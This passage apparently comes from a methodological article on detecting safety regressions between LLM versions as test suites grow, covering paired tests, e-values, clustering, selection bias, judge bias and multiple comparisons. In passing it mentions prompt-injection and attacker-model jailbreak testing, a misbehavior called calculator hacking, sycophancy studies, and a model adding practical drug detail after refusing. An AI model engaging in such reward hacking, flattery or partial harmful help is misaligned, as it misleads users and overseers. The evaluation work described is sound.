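To set a tolerance, a developer needs to know how failures on the suite relate to failures in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's predictions with what happened after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, suites of deliberately challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for regenerating responses to a representative sample of past conversations.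 The comparison covers few categories, but it suggests that a valid flag on a difficult suite can be a poor guide to whether users will see more failures. The representative method also underestimated one misbehavior, which the paper calls calculator hacking, by a factor of 21. Such studies cover only versions that the developer released, so they cannot show whether it was right to block the others.

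### Rules to fix before the first batch

A developer can write down any of these rules before testing starts:

| Priority | Rule | If an early flag disappears | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | One exact McNemar test at 200 items, level 0.05 | Early results do not count | Flag |
| Few missed regressions | The same test at level 0.11; an early p-value of 0.05 or less pauses the release | The pause lasts until 200 items | Pause at 50, flag at 200 |
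| Freedom to keep adding items | E-value with factors 1.6 and 0.4, updated once per batch, flag at 20 | The flag stands, and later items only refine the estimate | Flag |
| A limit on the rise | Release only if the upper limit at 200 items is below five points | The old version stays in use either way | No release |

All four rules hold the new version back at 200 items. They differ mainly in what the developer may do before then and in what happens if the suite keeps growing.

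*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) argues that researchers should never regret gathering more data. The e-value rule ensures this for a single comparison, because a flag stands whatever happens later, but this is harder to ensure when the developer tests many categories at once. In the paper's example, a standard method limits the share of false flags among all flags, and strong evidence in one category lowers the threshold for flagging others. More data can then remove a flag, even in a category that received none of the new items. Using each category's highest e-value so far would prevent this, but it can push the error rate above its limit.

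The remedy is to shrink the highest value with a formula called an adjuster. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) describes adjusters as insurance against losing evidence, but they can require much more evidence to raise a flag. One of the formulas that Tavyrikov and colleagues use takes the square root and subtracts one, so an e-value must reach 441 before the adjusted figure is 20. With factors of 1.6 and 0.4, that takes 13 straight failures instead of seven. Giving each category a fixed share of the allowed error is simpler, because it needs no adjuster and no flag has to be withdrawn.

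The tolerance rule is strict, but with 200 items and the observed disagreement rate of 8%, an equally safe new version would pass about 80% of the time. If a version fails, Zhang and colleagues would end the attempt there. Another try needs new data or a sequential plan the developer set out beforehand, because adding items until the limit drops below five points would defeat the rule's purpose.

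*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, gives a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the interval includes the threshold. In its example, an agent passes 90% of trials against a requirement of 85%. The verdict is inconclusive at 50 and 100 trials and a pass at 200. The stated guarantee assumes that the number of trials is chosen in advance, so a developer who checks at all three sizes needs a sequential version. Zhou and colleagues' method combines a tolerance with repeated checking. It would probably stay undecided on this suite, because the estimated rise at 200 items is exactly five points, and no fixed bet on a rise above or below that figure would have made money.

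## When the added items break the test's assumptions

All the methods so far assume that both versions run on every added item, that each item contributes independent evidence, that nobody picks items because of how one version did on them, and that the grading treats both versions alike. Growing suites often break one of these assumptions. A test can then raise or remove a flag for reasons unrelated to safety, and more data may only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

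### Items that only one version has run

To save money, a developer may want to reuse the old version's stored results. In a constructed case, the old version failed 4 of the 200 items that were in the suite when it was released. The developer then adds 100 harder items and runs only the new version on all 300. It fails the same four original items and 15 of the harder ones. Comparing 19 failures in 300 with 4 in 200 gives a one-sided Fisher's p-value of 0.017. The developer flags a regression, although both versions had the same results on the 200 items they were both tested on.

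The test's arithmetic is right, but the null hypothesis of equal failure rates is false simply because the new version was tested on harder items. Boschloo's test, an e-value or a confidence interval would be just as misleading.

The remedy is to run the old version on the 100 new items. If it fails the same 15, there are no discordant pairs and no sign of a regression. If it fails only five of those 15 and nothing else, there are ten discordant pairs, all against the new version, and the exact McNemar p-value is 1/1024. Either outcome is compatible with the stored comparison. After the rerun, the earlier rules apply again. If the old version is no longer available, the developer can compare the versions only on the 200 shared items and check the new version's 15% failure rate on the 100 harder items against a fixed limit.

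Easy items cause the opposite error. Suppose the new version fails 12 of 200 items and the old version fails 4 of a separate 200 of the same kind, which gives a Fisher p-value of 0.035. The developer then runs only the new version on 200 easy items, and it passes them all. The failure counts are now 12 in 400 against 4 in 200, the p-value rises to 0.34, and the flag disappears.

A developer who can afford only one run per item can still compare two versions fairly by randomly assigning each item to one of them. An update usually makes some items worse and others better, but the usual justification for Fisher's test under random assignment covers only the case where no item's outcome changes. In *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) proved that the test remains valid when changes in both directions cancel out on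 average, provided that each version gets exactly half of the items. With an unequal split, doubling the one-sided p-value is enough to keep the test valid. They also proved that the exact McNemar test remains valid under such canceling changes when the developer pairs similar items and randomly assigns one item in each pair to each version. These guarantees concern the average over the items in the pool, and generalizing further requires a pool that represents a larger set of items.

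### Categories that change weight

Running both versions on every item does not prevent a regression in one category from getting lost in the total. In this constructed suite, six categories have 50 items each, and only cybersecurity has become worse:

| Items | Failed only by new / only by old | Exact McNemar p, one-sided | Rise in failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (50) | 6 / 0 | 0.016 | 12 |
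| Other categories (250) | 5 / 5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| All (300) | 11 / 5 | 0.105 | 2 |

Unlike items that both versions pass, the ten disagreements in the other categories affect McNemar's test. They hide the regression by adding random variation but no net difference between the versions.

The overall rise is an average of the rises in the categories, weighted by each category's share of the suite:

$$\Delta=\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j.$$

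If the developer adds 150 cybersecurity items and both versions behave on them as they did on the earlier ones, the overall rise goes from 2 points to 5.3, even though neither version has changed. A larger suite with a different mix of items measures a different quantity, so its result can differ from the first suite's even if both are correct.

A small overall difference can therefore conceal a large difference in one policy area. Anthropic reports that most of the 1.67-point gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on single harmful requests comes from requests about illegal substances. If each of the suite's 16 policy areas had the same number of prompts, the gap in that area would be more than 13 points.

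One remedy is to fix the weights before testing and keep them when the suite grows. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target mix, which defines what the evaluation should estimate, from the sampling mix, which determines where the data come from. If category j has a share q_j of the target mix and the developer samples it with probability π_j, each result in that category gets weight q_j/π_j. The weighted results then average to the rise for the target mix.

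Suppose cybersecurity makes up 10% of real requests but half of the suite. Each cybersecurity result gets a weight of 0.2 and every other result a weight of 1.8. A 12-point rise in cybersecurity and none elsewhere gives a plain average of 6 points and a weighted average of 1.2. Fisher's and McNemar's tests do not apply to the weighted results, because these do not behave like fair coin tosses. The developer can instead use anytime-valid intervals for bounded scores and compare them with a tolerance. These intervals become wide if a category's share of the suite is far below its share of real requests, because each of its results then has a large weight.

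Weighting cannot help with a category that had no items before the evaluation set grew. The developer has to treat that category as a separate comparison or define a new target that includes it.

### How developers change their suites

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard set of requests for disallowed content as saturated, meaning recent models pass almost everything. OpenAI planned to replace it in published results with a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which contain longer conversations modeled on real use, and warned readers to expect lower scores. Anyone who compared an older model's score on the first set with a newer model's score on the second would see a regression that might not be real. The card avoids this by giving results for old and new models on both sets.

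Later cards contain smaller changes. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two categories overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. A merger can create or remove a flag. Suppose one category has five discordant pairs, all against the new version, and another has one against the new version and four against the old. The first category raises a flag by itself (p = 0.031). After a merger, six of the ten pairs are against the new version, and the flag disappears (p = 0.38). Conversely, two categories with four and three discordant pairs, all against the new version, raise no flag separately but do when merged (p = 0.008).

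For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two sets of prompt-injection tests, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, because recent models were already scoring near the maximum on them. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores in the model's system card with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

Anthropic replaced its test for influence operations between the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The new suite has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, covers less obvious forms of manipulation, and counts partial help toward a harmful goal as a failure. In a separate test of resistance to cyberattack requests, Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, upgraded a grader and standardized on eight runs per model.

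Both companies handle most of this correctly by retesting earlier models on the revised suites. However, OpenAI's comparisons use the latest version of each earlier model. If that model has changed since its release, the baseline has changed too, and a slow decline can go unnoticed. Testing a frozen copy of the old model avoids this.

Retiring a saturated set also makes regressions harder to detect, because the set can still show a decline even though it cannot show further progress. If the old version passes every item, five failures by the new version are enough for a flag. A developer can stop publishing the scores and still run the set before each release.

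### Repeated runs and paraphrases

Developers often enlarge a suite by sampling several responses to each prompt or by rewording prompts. Suppose the new version of a model starts to comply with one harmful request, and the suite contains that request in five wordings. This produces five discordant pairs, all against the new version, and McNemar's test flags a regression with p = 0.031. But the model's behavior has changed on only one request, and with one discordant pair the p-value is 0.5.

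The standard measure of this problem is the design effect. If each prompt has m responses and any two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average failure rate is larger than for independent responses by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 40 prompts, ten responses each and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 400 responses carry about as much information about the failure rate as 73 independent ones. If each version had its own 40 prompts, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level that treated all the responses as independent would raise a false alarm about 24% of the time.

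More responses per prompt help only up to a point. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which samples eight responses from each of four models on 200 prompts, explains why. The paper splits the variance of one prompt's average into two parts. With p_i for the failure probability on prompt i and K for the number of responses,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_i)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac1K\,E[p_i(1-p_i)].$$

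Only the second part shrinks as K grows. The first part remains because some prompts are harder than others. In the example with 40 prompts, even a million responses to each would give no more precision than 80 independent responses.

A comparison of two versions is more precise when they share prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. For an uncertainty estimate based on resampling to reflect this, the analyst has to draw whole prompts, each with every model's responses. The uncertainty still depends on how much the change between versions varies from prompt to prompt.

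In a hypothetical comparison, two versions of a model each give ten responses to each of 40 prompts. The old version fails on 30 of its 400 responses and the new one on 52. A one-sided Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.007. But the number of failures changed on only eight prompts, by +10, +10, +4, +2, +2, +2, −6 and −2. If the versions were interchangeable, each of these changes would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. Of the 256 possible sign combinations, 32 give a total rise of at least 22, so the prompt-level p-value is 0.125.

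Both calculations make sense, but for different questions. Two prompts went from no failures to ten out of ten, so the new version clearly behaves differently, and it fails more often on these 40 prompts. A release decision usually depends on whether it would also fail more often on other prompts of the same kind, which is much less certain because the evidence comes from eight prompts that point in both directions. Sudijono and colleagues also show that randomization tests, such as the sign-flipping test, can raise too many false alarms when outcomes are not simply pass or fail and only the average change is zero.

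*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It analyzed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, from eight model variants under three sets of instructions. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. This reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716 and meant the published intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The study also tested the main difference at prompt level by ranking three generations of models within each prompt, and it remained highly significant, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³. A borderline regression would probably have lost its significance after a correction of that size.

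*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. In one measurement, this reduces 670 graded responses to 52 units.

Clustered standard errors are a common alternative. They add to the usual variance the products of deviations within each cluster, such as several questions about the same text:

$$SE^2_{\text{clust}}=SE^2+\frac1{N^2}\sum_t\sum_{i\ne j}(y_{i,t}-\bar y)(y_{j,t}-\bar y).$$

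Here y is the result on question i of cluster t, and N is the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations of one model on clustered questions. The clusters varied in difficulty, and the amount of variation was itself random. On small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals contained the true rate as often as they should have. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian analysis that modeled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because it assumed the model that had generated the data. The failure of the clustered standard errors is the more useful finding for a small suite, because the formula needs many clusters to work well.

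The earlier rules still work if the developer treats each prompt, with its paraphrases, as one item. For McNemar's test, the developer can randomly choose one response per prompt from each model version. For an e-value, the developer bets once per prompt, and for a tolerance, the interval must use the number of prompts as its sample size. Additional responses make each prompt's result more precise, but only new prompts increase the sample size.

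### Items chosen because a version failed them

Developers tend to add prompts that have caused trouble. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such prompts make a test more informative about known weaknesses, but they can bias a comparison in two ways.

The first problem is regression to the mean. Suppose both versions have a random 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts on any run. The developer runs the old version once and keeps the roughly 100 prompts it fails. The old version's stored failure rate on those prompts is 100%, while the new version fails only about ten of them. If the developer runs the old version on them again, it also fails only about ten, and the apparent improvement disappears.

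*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives a small example. It sampled five responses to each of 5,694 safety prompts from a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and then 150 fresh responses. Seven prompts for Qwen and eight for Gemma produced at least one failure in the first five responses and none in the next 150. A developer who had added those prompts to a suite as known failures would probably have seen the next version appear to fix them all.

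The second bias remains after a rerun. Suppose each version reliably fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts and 30 of those are the same, so the versions are equally safe. If the developer keeps only the 50 prompts that the old version fails, the old version fails all 50 again and the new version fails 30. All 20 discordant pairs favor the new version, and a real regression could easily go unnoticed. Keeping only the prompts that the new version fails would instead falsely flag a regression, with a one-sided McNemar p-value of about one in a million. This can easily happen when a team probes a release candidate for weaknesses and adds what it finds to the suite.

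OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its card for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models had generated a fixed set of prompts to break earlier GPT models' safeguards, and OpenAI calls those models' lower refusal rates "expected". Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This is a good check on whether Astra merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but the comparison still disadvantages the earlier models because the attackers had targeted them. OpenAI's other test is fairer in this respect because its attackers adapt to the responses of whichever model they face.

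A developer can remove the bias by selecting prompts the same way for both versions. In the example, the developer would keep all 70 prompts that either version fails, which gives 20 discordant pairs in each direction. McNemar's test and the betting test are then valid again, because equally safe versions are equally likely to contribute a prompt. Estimates of the failure rate and its rise are still too high, because the developer left out the 930 prompts that both versions pass. To check the rise against a tolerance, the developer needs the number of prompts screened or a separate random sample.

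### Auditors who choose the next case from the last result

Some testers go further and pick each new case in light of all the results so far. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that such data cannot support conclusions about average performance, because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases. They ask what an auditor can test instead, and propose two null hypotheses:

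- No failure mode exists. In every group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of all inputs, the model's pass rate is at or above a threshold.
- The auditor's strategy works. Within a set budget, the auditor starts to pick groups with pass rates below the threshold, and picks only such groups from then on.

Rejecting the first hypothesis means that the model has a weak spot somewhere, while rejecting the second means that it has passed this particular audit. A poor auditor can miss a weak spot, so the two are not exact opposites. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that they become opposites as the budget grows if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode. Without that condition, passing the audit does not prove general safety.

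They test both hypotheses with e-values. As a constructed example of the first, let the threshold be a 90% pass rate, and let the auditor bet that the chosen group has a pass rate of only 60%. A failure multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Three failures in five cases bring it to 28, which is above the threshold of 20. If the true pass rate v is at least 90% in every group, the expected factor is

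$$4(1-v)+\tfrac23v\le1,$$

whichever group the auditor picks next. The guarantee therefore survives adaptive choices and early stopping. In some of their experiments, the method reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

The auditor may choose any group but must draw the case from it at random. Adding a prompt that the model is already known to fail breaks the guarantee. The method also tests one model against a fixed threshold. To compare two versions, a developer could keep the earlier factors of 1.6 and 0.4 and test the hypothesis that the new version is no worse in any group. Under that hypothesis, each discordant pair has at most an even chance of going against the new version, whichever group it comes from. A flag would mean that some group has become worse, even if the overall failure rate has stayed the same or fallen. Fixed-size tests and ordinary confidence intervals offer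 no comparable protection here.

### Judges that treat the versions differently

Language models grade most large safety evaluations, and they make mistakes. If a judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly marks a share f of safe responses as failures, a version with true failure rate θ gets a measured rate of

$$r=s\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

If s and f are the same for both versions, the measured rise is s − f times the true one. Such errors weaken the test but cannot create a regression where none exists. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, make a similar argument about models they had trained on different sets of principles. A general bias in the judge would affect all the models, so it would not explain differences between them. But they note that a judge might also react to one model's distinctive style, so they repeated the main analysis with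 two sets of grading instructions, one of which gave the judge more discretion. This is a sensible check, though both sets of instructions could share the same bias.

If the judge wrongly marks safe responses as failures more often for the new version than for the old one, a larger suite makes the false regression more likely to reach significance. In a constructed example, both versions fail the same 2% of items, and the judge catches all of those failures. It also wrongly marks 1% of the old version's safe responses and 4% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version explains its refusals at greater length. On 100 items, we would expect about four discordant pairs against the new version and one against the old, which is not significant (p = 0.19). On 1,000 items, the expected counts are 39 and 10, and the p-value is about 0.00002. With enough items, every method in the earlier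 sections would report a regression of about three points, because the rates at which the judge marks failures do differ by that much.

When Anthropic investigated Fable 5.1's lower score on harmful requests, it found a change in style of this kind. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail as part of harm-reduction advice. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still counted them as failures. Whether this is a regression depends more on the grading standard than on any p-value.

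The remedy is for people to grade a random sample of responses from each version without knowing which version wrote them. That gives estimates of s and f for each version, and solving the formula above for θ corrects the measured rates:

$$\theta=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

For the new version in the example, (5.92% − 4%)/(100% − 4%) = 2%, which is the true rate. The interval must also include the uncertainty in s and f, so it will be wider than the uncorrected one. If the judge almost never misses a real failure, it takes less work to have people regrade only the items on which its verdicts for the two versions differ (49 out of 1,000 in the example). The developer then runs McNemar's test or the betting test on the corrected verdicts.

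Human grading has errors too. When OpenAI checked its grader of factual claims for GPT-5, people agreed with it 75% of the time, and inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader was right more often than the people at finding errors.

### Testing many categories at once

Separate tests for each category avoid dilution but create more chances for a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability, the probability of at least one false flag is 34% with eight independent categories and 56% with 16. Exact tests on small counts have lower false-alarm rates, but the risk still grows with every category.

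In its table for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI marks significant changes in eight categories of disallowed content but doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. The share of acceptable responses fell by 5.1 percentage points for sexual content and 7.7 for hate, but only the drop for sexual content was significant. A paired test depends on how many items the two versions disagree on and in which direction, so a larger drop can be less certain.

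The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of categories, so adding categories can also make a flag disappear. Suppose one of eight categories has eight discordant pairs, all against the new version, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0039. The corrected level is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, so the developer flags a regression. If the developer then adds eight more categories, the level falls to 0.0031 and the flag disappears, although that category's results haven't changed. The developer can prevent this by giving each category a fixed share of the allowed error and reserving some for future categories.

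For exact tests, the developer can often divide the significance threshold by less than the number of categories, as Robert Tarone showed in 1990. A category with only three discordant pairs can never produce a one-sided p-value below 0.125, so it cannot raise a false alarm and need not count toward the divisor. In a constructed example, eight categories have 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 12 discordant pairs. Only the last three can reach 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so dividing by three is enough. The category with seven pairs can then raise a flag if all seven go against the new version (p = 0.0078), which it could not do after dividing by eight. The correction remains valid because the divisor depends only on the number of discordant pairs, not their direction.

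Any correction also makes real regressions easier to miss. A developer who fears missed regressions more than false alarms can leave the tests uncorrected and investigate each flag. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-5-main, a GPT-5 model that had significant regressions from GPT-4o in two categories. Researchers read the failures in one category, sexual exploitation, and judged their severity to be low. Reading the responses can show a developer things that no correction can, such as how severe the failures are, but the team should set rules for the review in advance, or it may explain away every inconvenient flag.

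A developer who keeps checking as the suite grows needs more data if they want a separate answer for each category. Hait compares one anytime-valid interval for a fixed mix of categories with separate intervals for each of J categories, which the analyst then combines into an overall interval. When the categories have equal weight and similar variation, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one. With 16 categories, it is at least four times as wide, and detecting a given rise takes at least 16 times as much data.

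Hait therefore recommends the pooled design when only one target mix matters, and separate intervals when people need local results or may want to change the weights later. Local results usually matter for safety, because a pooled interval would miss much of the cybersecurity regression in the six-category example. A workable compromise is to run one pooled test for the overall failure rate and separate tests for the few categories where a regression would do the most harm, and to divide the allowed error among these tests before the first batch.
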